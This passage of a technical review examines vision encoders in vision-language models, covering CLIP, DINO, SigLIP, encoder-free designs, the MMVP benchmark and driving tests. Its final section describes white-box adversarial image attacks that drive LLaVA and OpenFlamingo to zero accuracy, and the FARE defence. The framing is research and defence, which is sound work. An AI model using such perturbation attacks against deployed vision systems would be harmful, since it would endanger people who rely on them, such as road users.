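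The small language models also limit the results. On POPE, a model that answered "yes" to everything would score about 66.7 if half the correct answers were "yes". Many of the SmolLM2 models score within a point of that, and several models with quite different encoders score exactly 66.28. They were probably giving the same answer every time, in which case their scores don't reflect the quality of their encoders. ChartQA was too hard to be informative, with all 210 models scoring between about 7% and 15%.

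The ranking could change with larger language models, which might use details that these ones did not, or if training updated the encoder. Shen and colleagues found large gains from training CLIP further, and a weaker starting encoder may have more to gain. Driving models usually have bigger language models than these, and none of the 11 benchmarks measures distance, motion or the effect of deliberately altered images.

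### Predicting a good encoder without training a model

Yang and colleagues trained the 210 models to test a cheaper way of choosing an encoder, which they call RAVEL. It needs only a set of image-caption pairs, 1,000 by default. For each image i, the software finds the 100 most similar other images according to the encoder, and for the matching caption the 100 most similar other captions according to the language model. It then counts how many pairs appear in both groups. With k = 100 and n = 1,000, the score is

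$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_{\text{image}}(i) \cap N_{\text{text}}(i)|}{k}$$

Suppose the image shows a bus at the kerb. If 40 of its 100 nearest images have captions that are also among the 100 nearest to "a bus at the kerb", that pair contributes 0.4. Random neighbours would contribute about 0.1. A high score means that the encoder groups images in much the same way as the language model groups their captions, before any projector has connected the two.

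Across the 70 encoders, the rank correlation between this score and the trained models' averages was 0.82 to 0.90, depending on the language model (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). The usual test, the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the encoder's output, had a correlation of only 0.48 to 0.59. Much of RAVEL's success depends on first rescaling the vectors so that a few dominant directions do not determine which images count as similar. Comparing images patch by patch instead of by one overall vector raised the average correlation from 0.78 to 0.85, which makes sense because LVLMs use the patch vectors.

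The correlations may somewhat overstate how well the method works. Yang and colleagues checked its design choices on the same models, and a score that only separated caption-trained encoders from the rest would predict much of the ranking. Still, agreement with a language model's groupings may plausibly explain why caption-trained encoders do well. A controlled experiment can test what the captions contribute.

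### What training on captions adds

Comparing the public versions of CLIP and DINO cannot isolate the effect of captions, because the models also differ in how much training they received. DINO learns without captions, by relating differently altered views of the same image. Training for OpenAI's CLIP went through 400 million images 32 times, while training for DINO went through 1.28 million images 300 times, so CLIP processed about 33 times as many images, counting repeats.

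Liu and colleagues removed the difference in data by training both kinds of encoder from scratch on the same 10 million images, with the same ViT-B/16 network and 20 passes through the data. Only CLIP received the captions. They first tested how well a simple classifier could recognise categories from each encoder's output, then put each encoder into LLaVA-1.5 and tested it on 20 sets of multiple-choice questions.

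| Test, % correct | CLIP | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier: ImageNet categories | 65.8 | 66.4 |
| Classifier: car models | 74.7 | 54.1 |
| Classifier: bird species | 52.3 | 43.0 |
| Classifier: flower species | 78.7 | 80.7 |
| LLaVA: text in images | 47.5 | 40.0 |
| LLaVA: general questions | 46.2 | 46.0 |
| LLaVA: reasoning | 41.2 | 41.5 |
| LLaVA: documents and charts | 33.2 | 33.1 |

Captions made a large difference to recognising car models and bird species and to reading text in images. They made little difference to the other tasks, which is surprising for documents and charts because those also contain text. Both encoders learned from images only 224 pixels wide, which may be too coarse for small print.

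Liu and colleagues also say that DINO was slightly better on vision-centred tasks, but their category averages show a lead of just 0.3 points, on reasoning. With only one trained encoder of each kind, that is too little to establish an advantage. They also chose the best checkpoint, or saved stage of training, using the same questions they report results on, which tends to inflate both encoders' scores.

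To see what CLIP and DINO had learned, the researchers searched the training images for pairs with a similarity score above 0.8 in one encoder and below 0.5 in the other. The pairs that scored high in CLIP tended to show the same type of object or contain the same words, even when they looked different. Those that scored high in DINO shared colours and visual style.

This fits how contrastive training works. A caption for a photograph of a shop may well repeat the name on its sign, and an advertisement for a car usually names the model. An encoder that captures those details can match more images with their captions. DINO's training does not similarly reward connecting the shapes of letters with a word. By the same reasoning, captions should help little with details people seldom write down, which is consistent with the near-identical scores elsewhere in the table.

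The form of the contrastive loss seems to matter much less than having captions. When Liu and colleagues replaced CLIP's softmax loss with SigLIP's sigmoid loss, the average in LLaVA fell from 41.4 to 40.8. Using a trained language model, Vicuna, as the text network gave 40.5. SigLIP 2's lead over CLIP in the larger comparison therefore probably comes from its data, size or additional training rather than the sigmoid loss.

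Ten million images is a small training set by current standards, and DINO-type training may benefit more than CLIP from a larger one. In 2025, David Fan and colleagues trained both kinds on a far larger scale, with networks of up to 7 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues included a 1-billion-parameter DINO network from that project in their comparison, but not the largest versions. With Qwen2.5, the network scored 11.9 on TextVQA, still far below CLIP's 32.6.

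### Encoders in current general models

SigLIP 2 has replaced CLIP in at least some leading open models. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen, 2025), Qwen started from Google's published SigLIP 2 weights, using the Large version for its 2- and 4-billion-parameter models and So400m by default for the bigger ones. It trained the encoder further on images of varying size, then froze the encoder and language model while training the projector on 67 billion tokens. It then trained all three together on about 2.1 trillion more.

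Qwen3-VL also connects its encoder to the language model at more points than LLaVA does. It takes vectors from three depths of the encoder and adds them to the first three layers of the language model, so details that the encoder's last layers discard can still reach the language model. Qwen3-VL has had so much extra training that a flaw in Google's SigLIP 2 weights may no longer exist in it. Finding the same flaw in both would be a reason to suspect that it came from SigLIP 2, but testing this would require Qwen's final encoder weights.

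Google's Gemma 3 uses one frozen SigLIP encoder. The origin of other open models' encoders is harder to establish from a general description. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kimi K2.5, a large open model, has an encoder of roughly 400 million parameters. That is about the size of SigLIP's So400m, but the similarity doesn't show that the encoder came from SigLIP. InternVL3 also has a separate vision encoder, but that fact alone doesn't establish how its developers trained it.

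Even less is known about closed models such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude. Their developers generally do not publish which encoder they use, how they trained it, or whether the model has a separate encoder at all. High scores do not show which encoder, if any, a model uses. Successful attacks do not show this either, because images altered to fool one network sometimes fool unrelated networks too.

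### Doing without a pretrained encoder

An LVLM can work without a separate vision encoder. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model divides an image into squares of 48 by 48 pixels and passes each through a small projection into the language model, whose layers must learn to interpret them. Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab, also has no separate encoder.

Chen and colleagues examined how much this costs in training. They built 11 language models of increasing size, up to 44 billion parameters, and trained each with and without a SigLIP 2 encoder. Both versions received the same images and one visual token per square of 32 by 32 pixels. The measure was the loss when predicting text that accompanies an image, which they fitted with the formula

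$$L(C) = E + K C^{-\gamma}$$

Here C is the training computation in arithmetic operations (FLOPs), E is the loss that no amount of computation can remove, and K and γ are fitted numbers. A larger γ means faster improvement. Chen and colleagues found γ = 0.378 without the encoder and 0.300 with it, so ten times as much computation would cut the removable part of the loss to 42% of its former size without the encoder and to 50% with it.

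At the largest scale measured, 10²¹ FLOPs, models without an encoder still needed about 1.6 times as much computation as models with one to reach the same loss. The fitted curves cross at about 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, with an 80% interval of 4 × 10²¹ to 10²². Chen and colleagues estimate that training Kimi K2.5 took roughly 10²⁵ FLOPs, so large developers can easily train at the scale of the predicted crossing.

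However, the prediction extends the curves to six times the largest tested budget, while the check on its accuracy extended them by a factor of only 2.5. It also assumes that the encoder stays the same size as the language model grows. The crossing is an average over different kinds of image. The curves cross early for science and maths figures, next for charts, and considerably later for screenshots, text in images and captions.

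The models without an encoder are slowest to improve at reading, and *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* measures this more directly. It gives each model the same text with three versions of the image: the real one, one with its patches shuffled, and a plain grey one. The difference in loss between the shuffled and real images is the "layout information", or how much the model benefits from the arrangement of the image's parts. Shuffling leaves the letter fragments within each patch intact but makes the words unreadable.

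The unit is the nat. If a model gives the correct next word-piece a probability p, its loss is −ln p nats, so a probability of one half costs 0.69 nats. Lowering the average loss by 0.70 nats therefore about doubles the typical probability of the correct word-piece. These are the losses on document images for a small language model with 323 million parameters, with a frozen SigLIP 2 encoder and without one:

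| Image given to the model | Loss with encoder | Loss without encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | 1.75 | 1.62 |
| Shuffled patches | 1.62 | 1.58 |
| Real document | 0.92 | 1.52 |
| Layout information | 0.70 | 0.06 |

Unshuffling the document raises the typical probability from 20% to 40% with the encoder, but only from 21% to 22% without it. The two models do about equally well on shuffled images, so nearly all of the encoder's advantage comes from the image's arrangement. For digits in answers about documents, replacing a grey image with the real one raised accuracy from 62% to 90% with the encoder, but by only 2 to 3 points without it.

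Another experiment used a smaller language model and replaced the direct pixel input with a randomly initialised copy of the SigLIP 2 network. After 8 billion training tokens, this model had 0.007 nats of layout information on documents, compared with 0.47 for one with the pretrained encoder. Over this period, the benefit came from SigLIP 2's pretraining, not from its architecture. A longer run might have changed the result.

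Models trained at full scale can learn much of this without a separate encoder. Gemma 4 12B and the final versions of two other encoder-free families, NEO and Mono-InternVL, reached 0.53 to 0.76 nats on the same documents, while recent models with encoders reached 0.65 to 0.82. LLaVA-1.5 reached 0.19. This low figure cannot be attributed to its CLIP encoder alone, because the model also takes smaller images and was trained much less than the newer models.

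At a similar number of visual tokens, Gemma 4 12B fell 0.20 nats short of the family's 26-billion-parameter model, which has an encoder. This suggests that giving up the encoder still makes a model worse at reading text in images. The result is compatible with Chen and colleagues' forecast, because they expect such text to be among the last areas where encoder-free models catch up.

Encoder-free models may still be influenced by a pretrained encoder. Some, including EVE, HoVLE and VoRA, learn partly by matching their visual features to those of such an encoder. If that encoder is CLIP-type, its errors could pass to the model even though the model contains none of its weights. To test for this, a researcher would have to retrain the model with a different teacher encoder, because the finished model has no encoder to swap.

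## Image pairs that CLIP confuses, and what a driving model may miss

An encoder can have a high average score across 11 benchmarks and still miss the same kind of detail every time. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used ordinary, unaltered photographs to look for details that OpenAI's CLIP consistently misses.

The Multimodal Visual Patterns (MMVP) benchmark has 150 pairs of images and 300 questions about them. To build it, researchers took images from ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics, a web collection, and computed a vector for each with CLIP ViT-L/14 and another with DINOv2. They kept pairs whose cosine similarity was above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2. If two pictures plainly differ and CLIP gives them nearly the same vector, at least one of the vectors probably leaves something out. The researchers identified the difference in each pair by eye and wrote questions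 about it, such as whether a dog faces left or right, or whether a butterfly's wings are open or closed.

A model answers about one image at a time and gets credit only if it is right about both images in a pair, so guessing between two options scores 25%. GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading model for images, scored 38.7%. Google's Gemini also beat guessing, while LLaVA-1.5 and the other models scored below 25%. Four volunteers answered 95.7% of the 300 individual questions correctly. That is about 13 wrong answers, which means at most 13 of the 150 pairs had an error, so the volunteers got at least 91% of the pairs right.

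The original LLaVA scored only 5.5%, much worse than guessing. The most likely explanation is that it often gave the same answer to both images in a pair, which makes one answer right and the other wrong, so the pair earns no credit. A language model would do this if it received almost the same vectors for both images, or if it preferred a particular answer regardless of the image.

### Nine kinds of detail

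GPT-4 sorted the questions into nine patterns. Tong and colleagues then made a second benchmark, MMVP-VLM, that tests CLIP-type models without a language model attached. It has 15 pairs for each pattern, and the model must match both images in a pair to short descriptions. These are the percentages of pairs matched correctly, with images 224 pixels wide:

| Pattern | What the questions ask about | OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | SigLIP So400m |
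|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Which way a school bus faces | 13.3 | 26.7 |
| Presence of a feature | Whether some element is there | 13.3 | 20.0 |
| State | Whether the ground is wet | 20.0 | 53.3 |
| Count | How many objects there are | 20.0 | 40.0 |
| Position | Where things are relative to each other | 13.3 | 20.0 |
| Colour | The colour of an object | 53.3 | 66.7 |
| Structure | Physical features of an object | 20.0 | 40.0 |
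| Text | Words and symbols | 6.7 | 20.0 |
| Viewpoint | Where the photographer stood | 13.3 | 53.3 |
| Average | | 19.3 | 37.8 |

One pair is worth 6.7 points in every row, so small differences mean little. When *VITRIX-CLIPIN* (2025) retested the same CLIP model, the model scored 6.7 on direction instead of 13.3.

OpenAI's average is low partly because Tong and colleagues chose original pairs that were hard for its encoder. The results for encoders not used in the selection are better evidence of a general weakness. The best of these, DFN ViT-H/14, averaged 39.3%, and an EVA-CLIP model with 5 billion parameters averaged 33.3%. Tong and colleagues concluded that larger networks and more data helped only with colour and state. Increasing the image size from 224 to 336 pixels raised the OpenAI encoder's average only from 19.3% to 20.0%.

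MMVP collects image pairs that CLIP confuses, so it does not measure how often CLIP fails on ordinary images. For example, text was CLIP's worst pattern in MMVP, yet in the controlled comparison by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, training on captions made an encoder better than DINO at reading. MMVP also leaves out any difference that DINOv2 misses. In the same controlled comparison, DINO's vectors were less sensitive than CLIP's to a change of orientation, so MMVP may understate how hard direction is for image encoders generally.

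### Why captions leave these details out

If a training photograph shows a yellow school bus facing left and its caption is "a yellow school bus", CLIP has to pick that caption out from 32,767 others in the batch, most of which describe things like dogs, kitchens and wedding cakes. Recognising a yellow bus is enough to do this, so encoding which way the bus faces does not lower the loss.

Suppose the caption does include "facing left". Direction matters only if another caption in the batch describes a yellow school bus facing right. If one caption in a million does (an invented figure), about 3% of batches contain one. In such a batch, an encoder that ignores direction scores the two captions equally and gives the true one a probability of one half, for a loss of log 2, or 0.69. Averaged over all batches, ignoring direction adds about 0.02 to the loss for this photograph and nothing for the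 far more numerous photographs whose captions omit direction.

Captions can also omit count, state and position. A caption may read "children at a crossing" without giving the number of children or mentioning that one has stepped off the kerb. Colour appears in captions more often, which may be why CLIP did best on it.

This account makes a prediction. If the wrong captions in a batch are too easy, harder ones should make the encoder learn more detail.

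### Objects that are not in the picture

Liu, Ji and colleagues tested that prediction while studying object hallucination, in which a model describes something the image does not contain. Researchers had mostly measured this in complete LVLMs, but Liu, Ji and colleagues wanted to know whether CLIP hallucinates by itself.

One test of CLIP used 500 photographs from each of three captioned collections (COCO, Flickr30K and NoCaps). For each photograph, CLIP received 28 captions, one correct and 27 that GPT-4 had made by editing the correct one. In 21 of the edited captions, GPT-4 inserted one to three absent objects, some of which commonly appear alongside the objects in the picture. In the other six, it removed or altered something.

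CLIP ViT-L/14 scored the correct caption above the other 27 for 19.0% of the photographs, compared with 3.6% for guessing. The best SigLIP model did so for 39.6%. The test is a little too strict, since a caption that leaves out an object, such as a dog, may still be true, but most of the wrong captions name things that are not in the photograph.

Liu, Ji and colleagues then trained CLIP further on about 16,000 photographs, adding near-miss captions like these to the usual wrong ones. The 336-pixel version of ViT-L/14 went from 23.3% to 88.8%. It improved just as much on the NoCaps photographs, which include types of object missing from COCO. These results fit the prediction, but GPT-4 edited the captions for both training and testing, so CLIP may have learned in part to spot GPT-4's edits.

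The effect on a complete LVLM was far smaller than on caption matching. LLaVA-1.5, retrained with an improved encoder, rose from 80.2 to 83.2 on a hallucination test with NoCaps images. CLIP's text network may account for some of the difference, because it can learn to recognise suspicious captions and LLaVA does not use it. The patch vectors may also have already held much of the missing information.

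### How much of the failure the encoder explains

For MMVP, Tong and colleagues first correlated CLIP's scores on the nine patterns with each LVLM's scores on the same patterns. The correlation was 0.87 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.71 for InstructBLIP (a relative of BLIP-2), which both contain CLIP-type encoders. They took this as a sign that CLIP's weaknesses carry over to the LVLMs.

However, Google's closed models Bard and Gemini had correlations of 0.79 and 0.72, as high as InstructBLIP's, while GPT-4V's was 0.31. Google's models may also have used a CLIP-type encoder, or some patterns may be hard for any model. Nine data points are too few to tell. The usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1 to 0.9 for a correlation of 0.71, and GPT-4V's interval covers most of that range.

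Tong and colleagues also tried to rule out the language model as the cause. GPT-4V scored 40.3% when they swapped the order of the two options and 37.3% when they replaced the letters with numbers. They concluded that the vision encoder was at fault. The experiment shows only that GPT-4V was not choosing by the order or labels of the options, so the language model could still have caused the errors in many other ways.

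Their more useful experiment changed the vectors that LLaVA receives and retrained the model each time. One method added CLIP's and DINOv2's vectors in some proportion, and the other interleaved them, which doubles the number of visual tokens. The last column shows results from a separate test of how well the model follows instructions.

| Model and visual input | Image width | MMVP, % of pairs | Instructions |
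|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, CLIP | 224 | 5.5 | 81.8 |
| LLaVA, CLIP | 336 | 6.0 | 81.4 |
| LLaVA, DINOv2 | 224 | 13.4 | 68.5 |
| LLaVA, 25% CLIP and 75% DINOv2 | 224 | 18.7 | 75.8 |
| LLaVA, interleaved | 224 | 16.7 | 82.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5, CLIP | 336 | 24.7 | 84.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5, interleaved | 336 | 31.3 | 81.8 |

Adding DINOv2 improved both models, so the encoder is part of the cause. The comparison favours DINOv2, since MMVP contains only pairs that DINOv2 can tell apart. But MAE, an encoder not used to choose the pairs, raised LLaVA-1.5's score from 24.7% to 27.3%, nearly as much as DINOv2 did at 224 pixels (28.0%). These are gains of four and five pairs out of 150.

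LLaVA-1.5 scored 18.7 points more than LLaVA, the largest jump in the table, with the same CLIP encoder and image size. The gain came from a better projector, more training data and a newer version of Vicuna, so information missing from CLIP's vectors cannot explain most of LLaVA's original deficit. However, LLaVA-1.5's score of 24.7% is still no better than guessing. The model may merely have stopped repeating one answer, without having learned to distinguish the paired images.

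### Newer models

*AMVICC* (2026) tested 11 later models on MMVP. The best was Meta's Llama 3.2 90B, which got at least 70% of pairs right on every pattern except count, a large improvement on GPT-4V. Other models were less consistent across patterns. xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 each answered 55.6% of the viewpoint questions correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Researchers still use MMVP to compare current models, as *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026) does with Qwen3-VL, InternVL3 and Gemma 3. However, the images and questions have been public since 2024, and some may be in training data.

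Models still struggle with the same kinds of detail on newer questions. On *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 27.5% on counting and 60.0% on states and attributes. Qwen3-VL's largest model scored 8.4% and 53.3%. These questions are harder than MMVP's, so the scores are not evidence that models have got worse. The scores also don't separate the encoder's errors from those of the rest of the model.

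*AppCon-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models judge the appearance of materials, suggests that Qwen3-VL's SigLIP 2 encoder may partly explain its lead over LLaVA-1.6, which uses CLIP. The language model or later training also matters, because Qwen3-VL's 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.2% on the benchmark's first task and the 8-billion version 65.2%, although both started from the same kind of SigLIP 2 encoder.

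Other researchers have tried to repair the encoder directly. *un²CLIP* (2025) describes a way of fine-tuning CLIP-type encoders to keep more visual detail, and the method raised SigLIP's score on counting from 33.3% to 46.7%. *VITRIX-CLIPIN* reports a substantial gain on MMVP-VLM after training CLIP with edited images and longer captions. The basic network stayed the same, so its design cannot have ruled out these details. Neither result shows how much a finished LVLM or a driving model would gain.

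### Driving questions with and without the picture

In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested 12 LVLMs, including two made for driving, on a benchmark called DriveBench. It has 19,200 camera frames and 20,498 questions about what nearby road users are doing, what they will do next, and how the car should respond. The researchers built it from DriveLM, an existing set of driving questions, but resampled the data to balance the answers because "going straight" was the right answer to 78.6% of DriveLM's multiple-choice questions about the car's own movement.

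Each model was tested on clear images, on 15 kinds of degraded image (such as rain, fog, snow, darkness and water on the lens), and on a completely black image. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to questions about how an object is moving. Each question had three options, so guessing gives about 33%.

| | Clear image | Black image |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.3 | – |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 |
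| Qwen2-VL 7B | 59.0 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 60.0 | 23.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 55.0 | 34.5 |

GPT-4o scored as well with no picture as with one. The questions name the camera and the object's coordinates in the frame, and a model can guess from these what a car in that spot is likely to be doing. LLaVA-1.5 kept answering "going ahead". Qwen2-VL 72B scored below the guessing level with a black image, probably because it sometimes declined to choose.

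This also makes the results for bad weather and darkness hard to interpret. Across the 15 kinds of degradation, GPT-4o's answers to these questions scored 35.3 on a quality scale, almost the same as its 35.4 on clear images. But it scored 36.5 with a black image, so the steady score is not evidence of robustness. People's scores, by contrast, dropped from 47.7 to 38.3. When the researchers mentioned the degradation in the question, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 6 points for rain and 13 for darkness, and some models began to answer that they could not tell from the image. In a car, that answer is often safer than a confident guess, but the models seldom gave it unless the question mentioned the degradation.

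Xie and colleagues did not swap encoders in DriveBench, so its results do not isolate the encoder's effect. Several models scored about the same without the picture, which means their scores do not depend on the encoder's output and cannot show whether it works. Dolphins, the driving model known to contain CLIP ViT-L/14, scored 9.6 on the quality scale with clear images and 11.0 with black ones.

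Some of the results suggest that the fault is not in the encoder. When asked directly, LLaVA-1.5 13B identified the weather problem in 61.6% of cases and motion problems in 79.8%, though it did much worse on other kinds. Information about the weather was apparently reaching the language model, which did not use it when answering questions about traffic. LLaVA-NeXT, which also has a CLIP-based encoder, scored 20.5 points lower without the image, so having a CLIP encoder does not by itself stop a model from using the image.

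GPT-4o's individual mistakes come closest to MMVP's patterns. It misjudged which way a car was facing, and sometimes inferred an object's direction from its position in the frame instead of its orientation. It also answered "going ahead" for a car whose indicator showed it was turning. The encoder may have lost these details, or the language model may have relied on a shortcut. Xie and colleagues removed many questions that depended on such subtle cues or on several frames, and favoured ones that GPT-4o could answer. This made the benchmark fairer to models working from a single image, but also removed some of the best material for testing an encoder.

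Newer models can depend heavily on the picture when the answers are hard to guess. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a set of 522 tasks about images and video, GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% normally and 6.6% with the images and video removed. A driving test with answers that are also hard to guess, run on one LVLM with two different encoders, would show much more than DriveBench can about whether the LVLM inherits its encoder's confusions.

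### A pedestrian at 50 metres

Some losses happen before the encoder has done any work. Consider a camera whose image is 1,920 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees. Its focal length, measured in pixels, is

$$f = \frac{1920/2}{\tan 30^\circ} \approx 1663$$

and an object of height H at distance d is fH/d pixels tall. A pedestrian 1.7 m tall at 50 m is therefore 1663 × 1.7 / 50, or about 57 pixels tall. Shrinking the frame to a width of 336 pixels, with its proportions kept, leaves about 10. One patch in LLaVA-1.5's encoder is 14 pixels tall.

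If the pedestrian is half a metre wide, then at 50 m they are about 3 pixels across in the shrunken image and fill about 15% of one patch. They are as tall as a patch only when the car is within 35 m. A car at 80 km/h covers 50 m in 2.25 seconds.

The encoder may still register a pedestrian smaller than a patch, since the figure's few dark pixels change the encoder's input. But captions seldom mention a tiny figure in the distance, so the encoder may miss the pedestrian because of its training as well as because the image was shrunk.

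A driving system does not have to shrink its images this much. *From Pixels to Words* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes NEO-ov, an LVLM without a pretrained encoder that accepts images at their original size and makes one token for each 32-by-32-pixel patch. A frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels would give about 2,040 tokens, and the pedestrian would be nearly two tokens tall. Diao and colleagues also argue that CLIP and SigLIP discard texture and local geometry, but they do not test this by changing only the encoder.

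Tiling cuts the frame into pieces that fit the existing encoder. Covering the same frame takes 24 tiles of 336 × 336 pixels. The pedestrian is then about four patches tall, but the language model has to handle 13,824 visual tokens instead of 576, unless the system merges some. The tiles also need to overlap, or a boundary may cut a pedestrian in two.

A second camera with a narrower view is another option. With the same number of pixels spread over 30 degrees, the pedestrian is 122 pixels tall, or 21 after shrinking the image to a width of 336 pixels. Vehicles often carry several cameras already, but each one adds tokens, and the narrow camera helps only if the pedestrian is within its view.

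There is good evidence that current LVLMs can find things this small. *Mind What Matters for Reasoning* (2026) reports that images in V*, a visual search benchmark, average 2,246 by 1,582 pixels, and that its questions concern details covering less than 0.05% of the image. The pedestrian covers about 0.045% of the original camera frame. Qwen reports that its largest Qwen3-VL model scores 93.7 on V* with external tools, which add about 5 points. So the problem of the 10-pixel pedestrian is specific to particular designs, and engineers can avoid it if they have enough computing power.

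Higher resolution does not restore details that the encoder was never trained to keep. Going from 224 to 336 pixels raised LLaVA's MMVP score by only half a point. Visual search is also easier than driving in one respect, because the model gets its target from the question, while a driving model has to notice a pedestrian without being prompted to look for one.

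## The Robust CLIP experiment, which broke and repaired two models through their encoder

Tong and colleagues had to retrain LLaVA for each new encoder they tried, so the retraining may have caused part of any change in its score. Schlarmann and colleagues used a repaired CLIP encoder that they could swap into the finished model without retraining it. They used it to study failures on deliberately altered images rather than MMVP's confusions between ordinary photographs.

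### Two models with one encoder

The experiment used the 9-billion-parameter OpenFlamingo and the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. Both use OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 as their vision encoder, but OpenFlamingo's language model is MPT-7B, which receives the encoder's output through cross-attention layers.

Schlarmann and colleagues computed each altered image to attack the complete model, with access to all its weights. Few real attackers have that much access, so this is a demanding test for a defence. Because the attack exploits the encoder and the language model together, a collapse in performance cannot by itself show which part caused it.

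At ε = 4/255, LLaVA's caption score fell from 115.5 to 3.1, and its accuracy on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, fell from 74.5% to 0.0%. OpenFlamingo's caption score fell from 79.7 to 1.1, and its accuracy from 48.5% to 0.0%. At half that limit, ε = 2/255, LLaVA did almost as badly, with a caption score of 4.0 and an accuracy of 2.9%.

A score of zero is worse than a model would get by guessing without a picture, since many of the questions have yes-or-no answers. The researchers knew the correct answers and searched for images that steered the model away from them. The altered image therefore gives the model false information as well as hiding the scene, and this would be harder for other software in a vehicle to detect than a covered lens.

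### How FARE repairs the encoder

The repair is called FARE, short for fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings. It starts from OpenAI's encoder and keeps a frozen copy of it for reference. With φ as the encoder in training and φ₀ as the frozen copy, the loss for an image x is

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(x) = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|\varphi(z) - \varphi_0(x)\|_2^2$$

The condition under "max" restricts z to images within ε of x. Among these, the software looks for the image whose vector lies farthest from the vector that the original encoder gave to the unaltered image. It then adjusts φ to shorten that distance.

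Suppose the original encoder turns a photograph of a bus into the invented two-number vector (3, 4), and the worst altered version becomes (−2, 6). The loss is the squared distance between them, 5² + 2² = 29. After training, the worst altered version might become (2.5, 4.5), reducing the loss to 0.5.

The same loss also keeps the encoder's output on ordinary photographs close to the original. The unaltered image is one of the permitted versions z, so the loss is at least the squared distance between the new and old vectors for that image. If the loss is 0.5, the squared distance between the new vector for the unaltered bus and (3, 4) is at most 0.5. LLaVA's projector, which learned to translate the old vectors, can then still translate the new ones.

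Schlarmann and colleagues also proved that a small shift cannot disturb CLIP's matching of images and text very much. For any text vector t,

$$|\cos(\varphi(x), t) - \cos(\varphi_0(x), t)| \le \frac{2}{\|\varphi_0(x)\|_2}\,\|\varphi(x) - \varphi_0(x)\|_2$$

If the new vector for the unaltered bus is (3.2, 4.1), it is 0.22 away from the original vector, which has length 5, so no caption's similarity to the photograph can have changed by more than 0.09.

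An earlier method, TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), which Mao and colleagues published in 2023, lacks this protection. It trains on labelled ImageNet photographs with the loss

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} = -\log \frac{e^{f_y(z)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(z)}}$$

where f_k(z) is the cosine similarity between the altered image and the name of class k, and y is the correct class. This is close to the loss CLIP uses for matching an image to its caption, with ImageNet's class names in place of the captions. It rewards the encoder for keeping an altered bus nearer to "bus" than to the other class names, and puts no direct limit on what happens to concepts outside the list.

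TeCoA's loss also does not depend on a vector's length. If training changed the bus's vector from (3, 4) to (30, 40), the direction and therefore the loss would stay the same, while FARE's squared distance would be 2,025. Length matters because LVLMs use CLIP's vectors without rescaling them to length one.

Measurements on 500 ImageNet photographs show the difference. These are the average squared distances from the original encoder's vectors for the unaltered images, with both repaired encoders trained at ε = 4/255:

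| Encoder | Unaltered images | Worst altered images found at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.0 | 903.8 |
| TeCoA | 292.7 | 335.0 |
| FARE | 47.6 | 81.9 |

An attack moves the original CLIP encoder's output far from its output for the clean image. TeCoA makes this distance much smaller, but most of what remains is present even without an attack, so a projector trained on CLIP's vectors always receives unfamiliar input.

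FARE applies its loss only to the single vector that summarises the image, although LLaVA and OpenFlamingo also use the encoder's other output vectors. Schlarmann and colleagues tried including all the vectors in early experiments and found no improvement. Evidently, stabilising the summary vector also stabilises much of what the language model receives, even though the summary vector and the other vectors can differ in quality as input for an LVLM.

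The repair takes about 0.2% of the compute used in CLIP's original training. It makes two passes through ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs, which is 0.02% of the number of images CLIP originally processed, but searching for the worst version of each photograph multiplies the compute per photograph by roughly ten.

### The swap and its price

Schlarmann and colleagues then put the repaired encoders into both LVLMs without retraining anything else, and computed new altered images against each model. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5. The limit after each encoder's name is the ε used in its training, and all the attacks use an ε of 4/255.

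| Encoder | Captions, unaltered | Captions, attacked | Questions, unaltered (%) | Questions, attacked (%) | Text in images, unaltered (%) | Text in images, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 0.0 | 37.1 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2 | 31.7 | 20.7 | 9.3 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 109.9 | 31.0 | 71.7 | 23.0 | 31.9 | 9.1 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3 | 30.5 | 27.6 | 10.9 |

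With the stronger FARE encoder, LLaVA correctly answered 30.5% of the questions under attack instead of none, and OpenFlamingo improved from 0.0% to 21.0%. Only the encoder had changed, so the total collapse depended on the original encoder's weights. This is much firmer evidence than the correlations in MMVP that models inherit their encoder's weaknesses. Even with the FARE encoder, LLaVA still loses more than half of its correct answers under attack.

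FARE's advantage over TeCoA is mostly on unaltered photographs, where its caption score was 14 points higher. TeCoA answered slightly more questions correctly when the images were attacked.

Both versions of FARE make the model worse when nobody is attacking it. With the 4/255 version, LLaVA's score drops by 6.2 percentage points on general questions and by 9.5 on reading text, which is a quarter of its original reading score. On POPE, which tests whether the model can tell if a named object is present, the score drops from 84.5 to 76.3. Its score on science questions falls less, from 64.5% to 62.3%.

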